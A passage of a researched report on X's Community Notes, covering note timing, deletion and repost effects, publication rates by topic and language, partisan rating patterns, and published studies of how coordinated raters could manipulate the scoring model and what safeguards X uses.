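Notes also seem to make authors more likely to delete their posts. The 2026 study compared 36,136 posts on either side of the 0.40 threshold and found that the odds of deletion were 94.3% higher when a note appeared. This is an increase in odds rather than probability, so if 5% of posts would have been deleted anyway, the share would rise to about 9%.

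X didn't provide deletion times, so some authors may have deleted their posts before the note appeared. But a sharp jump in deletions at the threshold is hard to explain unless showing the note publicly made a difference. There was no such jump in posts that became unavailable because X suspended the account or the author made it private.

A separate study, described in a University of Rochester article, produced a smaller estimate, finding that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes stayed private. Huaxia Rui, one of the researchers, attributes this to authors' worry about their reputation. Deletion ends a post's spread, so estimates based on posts that stay up may miss part of the notes' effect.

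### How much spread is left to prevent

Notes can stop most later reposts while barely changing total engagement, because a post typically collects most of its reposts before its note appears. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its note, and a half-life of about 6 hours for reposts, meaning the time a post takes to collect half of them.

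If half of the remaining reposts happen in every 6-hour period, the share still to come after t hours is 0.5^(t/6). At 26 hours this is 0.5^4.33, or about 5%. The table is based on the assumption that a note stops 61.2% of later reposts no matter when it arrives.

| Note arrives after | Reposts still to come | Share of all reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79% | 49% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 31% |
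| 12 hours | 25% | 15% |
| 26 hours | 5% | 3% |

Even if a note stopped all reposts after 26 hours, it would reduce the total by only 5%. The roll-out study's margins of error were too wide to detect a 3% fall. Its finding and the later 61.2% figure can both be right because they measure different things. Chuai and colleagues give much the same explanation in the 2026 paper, and add that the effect on totals was smaller in the programme's early months.

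They also simulated what would have happened if every note had appeared the same length of time after its post. Notes appearing after two hours would have reduced total reposts by 52.3%, close to the 49% in the table. For notes appearing after 24 hours, the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

The measured falls in total reposts, 11.6% and 14.9%, are well above 3%. One reason is that early notes account for most of the reduction, and an average delay does not show how many notes were early. If half of all notes arrived after 6 hours and half after 46, the average delay would still be 26 hours, but notes would prevent about 15% of reposts.

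Reposting also slows less steadily than the formula assumes. Slaughter and colleagues' figures imply that when a note arrived 23 to 47 hours after the post, 11% of reposts were still to come, whereas steady decay would leave 7% at most. The 2026 study's half-life of 6.25 hours for noted posts is based only on reposts in the first 36 hours, so it is shorter than one based on all reposts would be.

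### Why agreement takes time

Bridging adds to the delay because a note has to wait for whichever side supplies fewer raters. X requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. If every rater approves of a note, it needs about ten ratings on average to meet that minimum when the two sides supply equal numbers of raters, and about 40 when only one rater in ten comes from the smaller side. If three in ten of the smaller side's raters object, the 40 rises to about 57. A plain vote with a minimum of five ratings could publish the note after the fifth.

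X's stability check then adds at least another half-hour. Raters never reach agreement on many notes. Bertani and colleagues applied both rules to notes from 2021 and 2022 and found that bridging left more of them without a verdict than the pilot's majority rule did.

Weighting raters differently might reduce the wait. Goyal and colleagues argue that the standard model needs extra ratings to average out people whose judgements carry little information about a note's quality. Their version gives more weight to raters whose ratings, after allowing for ideology, track the quality estimates the model learns from everyone. They tested it on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On heavily rated notes, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. Accuracy here means internal consistency, because there is no outside record of which notes are good.

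The saving in hours would probably be smaller, because rating can't start until someone has written a note. The roll-out study found that, after the worldwide launch, notes were written an average of 1.82 days after the tweet and displayed an average of 2.23 days after it. The two averages cover different sets of tweets, but they suggest that much of the delay was unrelated to bridging.

### Whether notes now arrive sooner

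Notes appeared faster between 2022 and 2024, though the studies' figures are hard to compare. In the roll-out study, the average delay fell from 2.85 days after the US launch to 2.23 days after the worldwide launch. The groups in Slaughter and colleagues' study imply a median of about 23 hours in spring 2023. In the 2026 study, whose posts run to June 2024, the median was 18.1 hours, but notes that arrived many days late raised the mean to 62.9 hours. Only 13.5% of Helpful notes in that study appeared within 5.75 hours, which the paper also gives as a half-life.

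Since mid-2023, X has shortened the time it takes to run the algorithm and display notes. It also automatically attaches existing notes to other posts with the same image or link, so a repeated falsehood can get a note without contributors having to write and rate a new one.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a more recent median "time-to-verdict" of 6.3 hours for notes written by people and 6.0 hours for notes written by AI. If time-to-verdict is measured from when a writer submits a note, it leaves out the time before submission, so it isn't evidence that the delay from post to note has fallen from 18 hours to 6. Faster drafting could shorten the time before submission, but the note would still need raters from both sides.

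### From one post to the whole platform

Chuai and colleagues describe the 14.9% as a system-wide effect, but it covers only posts that displayed a note and leaves out misleading posts that didn't. Slaughter and colleagues say their own results have the same limitation and that they could not estimate how many misleading posts go without notes.

In NewsGuard's October 2026 check of posts making false election claims, about 7% of the posts carried a note by the next day. If the noted posts were as popular as the others and each lost 14.9% of its reposts, notes would have prevented about 1% of all reposts in the sample.

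That estimate could be too low, because contributors tend to give more notes and ratings to tweets from verified users with many followers. If the noted posts had been five times as popular as the rest, the same calculation would give 4%. The effect on how many people saw the claims would probably be smaller, since Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced a post's total views by less than half as much as its total reposts.

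## What the public rating records show about raters and published notes

How much notes can affect a whole platform depends on how many posts display one. Outside researchers have used X's public records to count how many notes are published and study how people rated them.

### How many notes succeed

Estimates of the success rate range from about 8% to 13%, mainly because researchers divide by different totals. For January 2025, Selvam and colleagues calculated a rate of 7.9% among all notes. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found a rate of 10.85% in June 2026 among notes with at least five ratings. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) counted only notes that label a post misleading and found that 11.97% had succeeded by March 2025. Bertani and colleagues counted posts instead of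 notes, and found that about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note display one.

The 7.9% figure is the lowest because its total includes notes that could not appear. In March 2025, 16.9% of notes had fewer than five ratings, too few for the model to score. Without those notes, 7.9% becomes 9.5%. In 27% of notes, the writer argues that the post needs no correction, and X never displays these notes, whatever their status. If almost none of the successful notes are of this kind, 7.9% of all notes equals 10.8% of the notes that X could display. The figure for posts is higher because a post needs only one of its proposed notes to succeed, and posts in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data had 1.6 proposed notes on average.

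The rise from 7.9% to 10.85% is therefore no evidence that notes became more successful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the Helpful share instead fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. The share of writers still active six months after their first note also fell, from 63% of those who started in early 2023 to 44% of those who started in late 2024.

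All these rates leave out false posts for which nobody proposed a note. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* starts instead from 894 posts that fact-checkers in 22 countries identified as misinformation around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Of these, 11.7% had a note or another warning label, 19.5% were no longer on the platform, and 68.8% showed no sign of action. About one in seven of the posts still online had a note or label.

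### Partisan raters and busy raters

*Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) studied ratings from the pilot. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, it found that party strongly predicted how US contributors rated notes, and that contributors preferred to challenge posts by people they disagreed with politically. Contributors also tended to approve of notes by writers on their own side and reject notes by opponents.

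The pattern continued after the pilot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refitted the scoring model to 133 million ratings. Of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress, 95.0% fell on one side of the model's line, while 94.6% of the notes on Democratic members' posts fell on the other. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes fell in the writer's own partisan camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this may be because people write and rate notes in the same subject areas. Andreou and Sirivianos also found 17,926 contributors, 9.4% of those with a clear partisan position, who had written at least three notes that were close to the middle on average.

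A bridging system tries to correct for raters' partisanship, but not for the fact that a few people do most of the rating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings. Heavy raters also kept returning to posts by the same people. The number of different authors whose posts they dealt with levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 if they had chosen at random.

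Nudo and colleagues then estimated each rater's politics. They counted approval of a note that called a Democrat's post misleading as a rating against the Democrats, and rejection of the note as a rating in the Democrats' favour. By this measure, the busiest tenth of raters were the most sharply divided into two camps, the larger of which leaned Republican. The measure can't distinguish a partisan from a fair-minded rater who saw more false posts from one party, so it probably overstates bias somewhat.

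To find out how much the busiest raters matter, the researchers deleted their ratings and reran X's code with the two-week lock switched off. Without the ten busiest people, 4,587 of 152,565 notes lost Helpful status, or 3%. Deleting the busiest 10,000 had a much larger effect on rejected notes: only 69% of the notes rejected in either run were rejected in both. Those 10,000 people are about 0.8% of all raters. (The paper gives a percentage a hundred times smaller, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

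Three per cent is a lot for ten people to control, but the paper's description of the system as "structurally unstable" seems too strong when the other 97% of notes kept their status. Nudo and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the same number of ratings is deleted at random. Their test shows that many notes depend on the volume of ratings these people supply, but not that the raters' politics decided the results.

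### The change of rule in 2022

On 28 February 2022, Birdwatch switched from its 84% rule to the bridging algorithm and told contributors about the change in a banner. Bertani and colleagues treated the switch as a natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but can study somewhat like a trial. They compared the eight months before it with the seven months after.

They linked each rater to the people whose notes that rater had rated. A link was positive if the ratings were mostly favourable and negative if they were mostly unfavourable. They then divided everyone into two camps to minimise the number of misplaced links, meaning negative links within a camp or positive links between camps. The alignment score measures how far the number of misplaced links falls below the number in a network with the same links but shuffled signs. A score of 0.740 means the real network has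 260 misplaced links for every 1,000 in the shuffled one.

| | Before | After | After, earlier contributors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with two camps | 0.740 | 0.649 | 0.620 |
| Share of links that are negative | 0.320 | 0.390 | 0.446 |

Contributors became more critical of one another's notes, but their criticism followed the two camps less closely. The positions that the scoring model assigned to raters and notes also clustered less clearly around two peaks. Both changes are consistent with people beginning to judge notes on their merits instead of by who wrote them.

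The notes themselves did not clearly improve. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent judges to assess each of 160 notes, half from each period, on a scale from −100 (every judge finds the note unhelpful) to 100 (every judge finds it helpful). The average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The paper's discussion still describes the new rule as associated with more helpful notes. The researchers drew the notes at random, whatever their status, so they compared what people wrote in the two periods and did not test whether bridging selected better notes for display.

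The study can't establish that the new rule caused any of these changes, because no comparable group of contributors kept the old one. Twitter announced the rule together with an expansion of Birdwatch, and the number of raters rose from 6,155 to 12,813. Newcomers can't be the whole explanation, since the changes also appear among earlier contributors, but after the change those contributors were rating notes on different posts, about different news. The model also pulls people with few ratings towards the middle of the line, which can make a crowd look less divided than it is. The raters' positions drew together gradually over several months, which could reflect slow adaptation to the new rule or a slow change in the news or the membership.

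Bertani and colleagues suggest that negative ratings rose because newcomers could easily earn the right to write notes by rejecting obviously flawed ones. This explanation is unlikely because Twitter introduced that reward only in September 2022, the last month of their study.

### Rewarding agreement with the outcome

Contributors gain Rating Impact points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't, and they need a score of five before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing the Auditors* that this pressures people in the minority to rate notes the way they expect the majority to.

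Between the periods before and after 1 October 2022, the larger camp grew from 58.4% to 63.1% of raters, and those left in the smaller camp moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their positions matched the notes' positions fell from 0.792 to 0.525. Raters in the smaller camp also reduced the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else.

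The share of tweets whose first note eventually became Helpful also rose less on controversial topics (from 6.1% to 12.6%) than on other topics (from 6.2% to 19.9%).

October 2022 is a poor dividing line for such a comparison because the US launch and Musk's takeover both happened that month, and Twitter relaxed the standard for Helpful status at about the same time. The scoring model's prediction errors also grew sharply. If the model was measuring people's positions less accurately, its estimates would predict ratings less well even if nobody had started to conform.

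The incentive is also weaker on contested notes than it appears. Like X's filter on raters' records, Rating Impact doesn't count notes without a verdict, and most contested notes have none. Someone who wants points therefore has more reason to avoid contested subjects than to vote insincerely on them, which fits the shift in what minority raters chose to rate.

Bertani and colleagues and Alimohammadi and colleagues both found that raters had moved towards the middle, though at different dates. Bertani and colleagues interpret this as a decline in partisanship, while Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret it as a loss of independent opinion. The rating records can't show which interpretation is right because they contain only people's votes, not their private opinions.

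Alimohammadi and colleagues also worked out what conformity would do to the scores. In their model, a person reports

a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

where r is the person's private rating, m is the outcome the person expects, and ρ is the weight the person gives to his or her own opinion. Someone who privately rates a note 0.2, expects an outcome of 0.9 and has a ρ of 0.6 reports 0.48. The model assumes that ρ falls as notes become more controversial. The software then places some mild dissenters in the majority camp, and some note intercepts stay wrong however many ratings arrive. This is a proof about the consequences of conformity, so it can't serve as evidence that people conform.

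One proposed remedy weights raters by how predictable they are. The software fits the usual model and calculates the variance of each person's ratings around the model's predictions. It then fits the model again, giving each rater a weight of one divided by that variance. A rater with a typical error of 0.2 gets four times the weight of one with a typical error of 0.4. Someone who dissents consistently keeps full influence, because the model can predict their ratings. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this version predicted the following week's ratings with a mean error 5.7% lower and a median error 28% lower than the standard model's.

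Predicting ratings more accurately doesn't necessarily lead to better choices of notes. This scheme would give more weight to a rater who always votes with one party, because that rater is very predictable, and less to one who judges notes on factors the model leaves out, because those ratings would look erratic.

### A second line of disagreement

There is good evidence that many raters judge notes on such grounds. X's model places every rater on a single line. To test whether one line is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a version with two lines to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people.

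To compare versions with different numbers of lines, they hid 2% of the ratings and measured how well each version predicted the hidden ratings. For the full comparison, they had to use a smaller public release from July 2026, with 55.7 million ratings, because X had replaced the earlier one.

| Lines of disagreement | Error on hidden ratings | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 | |
| One | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
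| Two | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| Three | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The second line helps about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly helps at all. In the pilot data, adding a second factor lowered the error by only 4%. If the pilot figures were squared errors, as their size suggests, the comparable improvement is now about 12%. According to X's documentation, the model uses one factor to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones), and X expects to add more as the data grow.

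A second line might only separate one subject from another, or contested notes from uncontested ones. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos learned the raters' positions from eight topics, leaving out every note they had classed under COVID or Ukraine. They then kept those positions fixed, used half of the ratings on the COVID and Ukraine notes to place those notes, and predicted the other half.

| Error on hidden ratings | No line | One line | Two lines |
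|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second line improved the predictions more than the first did. The gain vanished when the researchers shuffled the second positions among people. So how people rate notes on guns or climate helps predict how they will rate notes on vaccines, even after accounting for their place on the main line.

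Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from the middle of the second line, while notes on immigration, the most divisive topic on the first, lie near it. The trust label is plausible but unproven, because nobody asked the raters how far they trust institutions. The second line in the transfer test correlated only weakly (0.26) with the second line in the main analysis, and just as strongly with the first. Part of the difference may be regional or linguistic. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti offer some outside support, having found that X's single line partly follows attitudes towards elites in some countries, including Japan and Brazil.

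A second line suggests another explanation for the changes of 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before Birdwatch changed its rule. If the war produced many notes that divided raters by trust instead of party, the two old camps would have become less distinct even if everyone had kept rating the same way.

The share of notes published varies greatly along the second split. From notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos selected the fifth that least divided left from right, then sorted those notes by their distance from the middle of the second line. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

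Adding a second factor to X's model would not get those notes published under the present rule. Suppose four groups of equal size rate a note that quotes a health agency. On both the left and the right, 90% of people who trust the agency approve of the note, and 20% of people who distrust it do. Approval is therefore 55% on each side, so the note doesn't split left and right. Under the assumptions of the earlier examples, its intercept is (0.55 − 0.17) ÷ 1.15 = 0.33, below the threshold of 0.40. A second factor would record which people support the note, but the intercept would still be 0.33.

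The real data show the same thing. The intercepts of these notes were low whether Andreou and Sirivianos fitted one line or two, and some of the notes may just be less helpful. X could change the rule itself, but it isn't obvious how. X would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both lines, and more if agreement across either line were enough. The additional notes would include corrections that both parties accept but people who distrust the sources reject.

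### Topics, countries and languages

Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten topics by keyword. The differences in publication are large:

| Topic | Published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
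| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

A note about a scam is four times as likely to be published as one about immigration, probably because people rarely have a political reason to defend a scam. The categories are rough, since only 21% of notes matched any keyword, and the keywords for scams include "fake" and "hoax", which can appear in a note on almost any subject.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap at four elections, using a different list of keywords. They compared notes about each election with all notes from the same weeks.

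| | Election notes with Helpful status | All notes with Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The gap is widest in the United States, where Twitter developed the system. Posts by well-known political accounts are especially unlikely to get a note rated Helpful. About 3% of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes ever had one rated Helpful, and for Kamala Harris's campaign account the share was below 0.1%. These figures exclude deleted posts, so they may be too low.

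Raters aren't the only cause of the gap. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues examined 98,685 English-language posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Their figures imply that contributors wrote a note for about 47% of the political posts and 57% of the others, so political posts fall behind before anyone rates a note. Contributors may expect notes on political posts to fail, or may prefer claims they can check.

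The model evidently finds the main political divide outside the United States too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this in 13 countries. They estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed, then tested whether these positions predicted which side of the model's scale the notes on an account's posts fell on. For two posts whose notes fell on opposite sides, the accounts' positions predicted which was on which side about 81% of the time on average, from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the model finds this divide, it also holds back notes that split people along it.

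Small languages have a different problem. Andreou and Sirivianos compared each language's publication rate before and after reweighting its notes to match the worldwide mix of heavily and lightly rated notes.

| | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Portuguese | 411,056 | 33 | 13.3% | 13.7% |
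| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |

Greek notes are published less often than average, but the difference disappears when they are compared with notes that have similar numbers of ratings. Of the ten languages studied, only Hindi stays below the worldwide rate after this adjustment. The adjustment may go too far, because publication itself brings a note more ratings. The software also identified languages by their characters and accents, which mixes up Spanish, Portuguese and French.

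The more basic problem is a shortage of notes. Greek notes make up 0.08% of the total, and only 149 had been published. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting raters in languages like Greek. They advise against lowering the threshold because an organised group could most easily take control of the results in a small community.

### True notes that divide raters

Critics object that a system based on agreement leaves true corrections unpublished whenever one side dislikes them. Low publication rates for notes on elections and immigration don't prove this, because people may write worse notes on those subjects. Testing this claim requires checking whether unpublished notes are accurate.

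StratNews Global's *Community Notes On X.Com "Failing To Counter False" Claims On US Polls* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading election posts in 2024 and found that 209 of them, or 74%, did not show accurate notes. Nudo and colleagues cite the group's report as evidence that most misleading posts with accurate notes never display them. But the group had no comparison sample of posts on uncontroversial subjects, and some of the notes may have gone unshown because too few people rated them rather than because raters disagreed.

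Notes that cite professional fact-checkers provide a larger sample of corrections that are probably accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of such notes in the United States reached Helpful status, well above the average, so raters do reward good sources. Nearly four in five still failed to reach it, though some of these must be duplicates on posts where another note succeeded, and others will have had too few ratings.

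Notes citing fact-checkers also succeeded more often when the writer was on the right (26.9%) than when the writer was on the left (17.6%). Bertani and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider fact-checkers biased, so a note from the right that relies on a fact-checker may give both sides a reason to accept it. If so, two equally accurate notes can have different chances of success because of who wrote them. Raters don't see the writer's name, so the difference presumably comes from the wording or the choice of post.

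Many accurate notes probably go unpublished, and the problem seems worse on divisive subjects. Nobody has measured how many go unpublished only because raters disagree. Specialists could judge the accuracy of a random sample of notes without seeing their ratings or status. Researchers could then compare how often X published the accurate notes on scams and on immigration, among notes with similar numbers of ratings.

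X could publish more contested notes by lowering the threshold or changing the penalties in the model, but this would let through false notes as readily as true ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that professional fact-checkers could complement the system on contested subjects. That would restore some of the missing corrections but weaken what makes notes acceptable to many readers. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of X's data, concludes that the features that make notes credible across the political spectrum also limit what notes can do about polarising content.

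## Simulations and analyses of manipulation by coordinated raters

The Community Notes scoring model assumes that raters give their honest opinions of notes, even if those opinions are partisan. Coordinated raters instead follow a shared plan to get a note published or keep it hidden. Researchers have tested how well the system resists this manipulation by combining simulated raters with X's public code and data.

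### Why a flood of votes from one camp fails

Suppose that ten raters at +0.5 all find a note helpful and ten at −0.5 all reject it. Its supporters then recruit more people from their own camp. 43 recruits would be enough to meet the pilot's 84% rule, because 53 of the 63 ratings would then be "helpful". Under the assumptions of the earlier examples, the same recruits have little effect, as with note A, and raise the note intercept only from 0.29 to 0.31.

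If nobody from the other side rates the note, its score levels off as more raters from one side are added. Ten unanimous raters at +0.5 gave an intercept of 0.35, and adding more could not raise it above 0.37.

Blocking a note is easier, because a note needs support on both sides and its opponents only have to reduce that support on one. If eight of ten raters on one side and six of ten on the other approve of a note, it scores 0.46. If five more raters on the second side object, the score falls to 0.37 and the note loses Helpful status.

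This protection against floods depends on knowing which side each rater is on. Community Notes infers that from past ratings, and contributors choose which notes to rate and how. A group could therefore give its members rating histories that make them look like opponents. If they all approve of the same note, the model counts their agreement as support from across the divide. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. Creating it takes far fewer accounts than a flood from one camp and doesn't depend on a software bug. Asking raters to declare a party wouldn't remove the weakness, because people can lie about that too.

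### A simulation with bad raters

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* uses simulated notes and raters because nobody knows the true quality of real notes or the motives of real raters. Each simulated note has a true helpfulness and position, and each rater has a true leniency and position. The raters respond according to X's equation, with some randomness. Each run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread among notes and raters as unevenly as on X. Truong and colleagues tuned the settings so that about 60% of ratings were "helpful", as in the real data.

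They then ran X's public code on these ratings and checked how many truly helpful notes it would publish. They counted a note as truly helpful if its true intercept and factor met X's limits.

Even when every rater was honest, the code missed many helpful notes. It missed only 1.3% of them when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, but with realistically sparse ratings it missed 30–40% in the baseline setting (more than 40% according to another passage in the paper). It missed over 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. The simulated attacks therefore target a system that already leaves many helpful notes unpublished.

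Truong and colleagues next turned some raters into "bad raters", who rate notes good enough to publish as if they were unhelpful and rate all other notes honestly. Indiscriminate bad raters do this to every good note, while coordinated ones do it only to good notes on one side of the main line of disagreement.

| | Indiscriminate bad raters | Coordinated bad raters |
|---|---|---|
| Notes they mis-rate | All helpful notes | Helpful notes on one side |
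| Share of raters at which none of those notes appear | About 12% | About 20% |
| Effect on helpful notes on the other side | They disappear too | Almost none |

The coordinated case is politically more serious because corrections with one slant vanish while those with the other appear as usual. The simulation suggests that such a group would mostly suppress good notes rather than fill the site with bad ones. At 20%, the share of targeted notes that the code publishes drops from about 20% to about 1%. Nearly all of those still published are unhelpful, but an unhelpful note is hardly more likely to appear than before.

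X's filter on raters' records should catch these people, and Community Notes' *contributor scores* describes it partly as a defence against manipulation. In the simulation, the filter removed most indiscriminate bad raters until their share of all raters reached about 12%. At that level, they had shifted the outcomes that the filter uses to judge everyone. Truong and colleagues blame the breakdown on the filter's failure. However, their supplementary results are much the same with the filter switched off, so it apparently gave little protection even while it was working. When the bad raters were coordinated, most of the people it removed were honest.

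The scoring model may explain more. The simulated population had no political camps, so the sharpest disagreement may have been between honest and bad raters. If the model treated those groups as the two sides, it would have scored every good note as one that only one side liked. That would also explain why the few published notes were unhelpful, since both groups rated such notes alike.

### What the 20% figure depends on

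The simulation picks its bad raters at random from the whole population, so they fall on both sides of the divide. A real group of partisans would mostly be at one end, where the model discounts their votes unless they disguise their positions. The simulated bad raters also know the true helpfulness and slant of every note, while real ones would sometimes misjudge a note and waste their votes.

How often bad raters misbehave also matters. Indiscriminate bad raters who misbehaved only about 70% of the time had to exceed 20% of the population before the system broke down.

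Other assumptions may make the system look safer than it is. The 20% figure applies when honest raters are not polarized and don't favour notes from either side. When Truong and colleagues added polarization and a preference for rating one side's notes, coordinated bad raters could suppress 90% of their targets while making up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how the two factors were combined.

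The size of the group needed also depends on its aim. In X's data from June 2025, 20% of the roughly 1.15 million raters would be about 230,000 accounts. The simulation assigns notes to raters, but real coordinated raters could choose to rate only the notes they wanted to suppress. The median note in mid-2026 had 37 ratings, and 20% of those would be seven or eight.

### How many ratings it takes to lift a note

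Selvam and colleagues studied manipulation of individual notes, mostly by raters with the opposite aim of getting a weak note published. They declare a conflict of interest, because four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X and the lead author, from Stanford University, was an intern there. Their findings about the core model are more believable because they reflect badly on X, but their claims about how well X's remedies work deserve more caution.

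In a simulation, researchers gave 100 invented accounts rating histories that spread them between −0.4 and +0.4 on the model's line. They then estimated how many extra ratings each real note less than two weeks old would need to pass the 0.40 threshold. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

| Notes with an intercept below | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
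|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the Helpful threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure of 10.7% assumes that accounts can take any position from −1 to +1. The figure falls to 7.0% if they are limited to the range the simulated accounts reached. Each row also includes the notes in the rows above it. If the two middle rows are separated, fewer than ten ratings could lift about 13.5% of notes between 0.13 and 0.24, but only 0.5% of those below 0.13.

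This kind of attack is unlikely to work on a note that raters on both sides have clearly rejected, but it can work on a mediocre or divisive one. The paper calls notes that score below the median "lower quality", but some may be accurate corrections that divided raters. Selvam and colleagues also found that a handful of ratings could push many published notes below the threshold.

These counts assume that nobody else reacts. Once a note appears under a post, more people see and rate it, and they may vote it down again. The coordinated raters would then need more accounts to keep it displayed, although a few hours might be enough. But the counts come from an approximate method, so a better-planned attack might need fewer ratings.

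### What an attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note under the core model costs $30.50. They assume ten accounts, each with a phone number that costs $3 a month, and ten ratings at 5 cents each, based on ten seconds of work per rating at California's minimum wage. Analysing the public data adds almost nothing to the cost.

The estimate leaves out all of X's additional safeguards. It counts only the final ten ratings, not the work of building the accounts' histories. Each account in the simulation rated 100 notes, so at 5 cents a rating, ten accounts would add $50. The total would still be about $80, which is little for a political campaign or a government. A group could spread that cost by using the same accounts on many notes, but this would make them easier to detect.

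### Safeguards and their drawbacks

Reused accounts leave a pattern because they repeatedly rate the same notes as one another. X looks for such patterns and can drop the ratings involved, or rescore notes without them and see which scores change most. Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best suited to synthetic consensus, though a group that acts only once leaves little to detect. Honest people with the same interests can also repeatedly rate the same notes. The risk of mistaking them for a coordinated group is probably greatest in small languages, where a few contributors do much of the rating.

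X also rescores notes without the most active 0.1% of raters (this would be about 1,150 raters in the June 2025 data). If the new score is too low, the note has to wait for more ratings. This limits the influence of accounts that a group uses repeatedly, and of the very active raters whom Nudo and colleagues studied. But it may also delay a good note because the most active volunteers rated it first.

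Requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero prevents one camp from getting a note approved just by flooding it with ratings. The rule does little against synthetic consensus, because the group's accounts already appear to be on both sides. It also delays notes whose raters come mostly from one side, as the earlier calculation of waiting times showed.

Phone verification makes each account more expensive. X requires a number from a trusted carrier and an account at least six months old. In the cost model, doubling the price of a phone plan would raise the total cost from about $30 to about $60. Stricter checks would also shut out legitimate contributors who have new accounts or the wrong kind of phone number. Puzzles that block automated voting also discourage honest raters and slow down the ratings.

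X could also raise the threshold or require more ratings, but then fewer notes would appear, and they would appear later. Adding dimensions to the model would make it harder for coordinated raters to imitate a varied crowd, but the extra dimensions might capture differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note. A note could then get credit for bridging a divide that doesn't matter.

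### Asking people chosen by the system

All these attacks work only if the group's accounts can rate the note they target. Selvam and colleagues therefore propose comparing a note's overall score with its score from a random sample of raters. If only 1% of accounts are eligible for a given note's sample, a group needs about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into it, which raises the estimated cost from about $30 to about $3,000.

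The version X introduced, called population sample filtering, uses ratings that X requested through notifications or a feed of notes that need raters. X recomputes the note's score from those ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the overall score, the note can't get Helpful status. Everyone can still rate any note, so this safeguard restricts access less than the others.

The hundredfold increase comes from the cost model, not from measurements on the live system. It would be smaller if X's requests reached a group's accounts more often than a random draw would. The check also needs enough people to answer the requests, which may be difficult for an obscure post. And it gives X more power over the result because the company decides whom to ask about which note.

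Three of these safeguards (the rescoring without busy raters, the minimum support from each side and the population sample) can only keep a note from being published. They make it harder to publish a bad note through synthetic consensus, but they don't help a good note that coordinated raters have voted down. Truong and colleagues simulated this second attack, which is also the easier one when a rule requires both sides to agree. Removing the ratings of correlated accounts can help against both attacks, provided X detects those accounts.

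### Giving some raters more influence

Goyal and colleagues designed their version of the scoring model to resist manipulation as well as to need fewer ratings. It adds one number per rater, ρ_u, to X's equation:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

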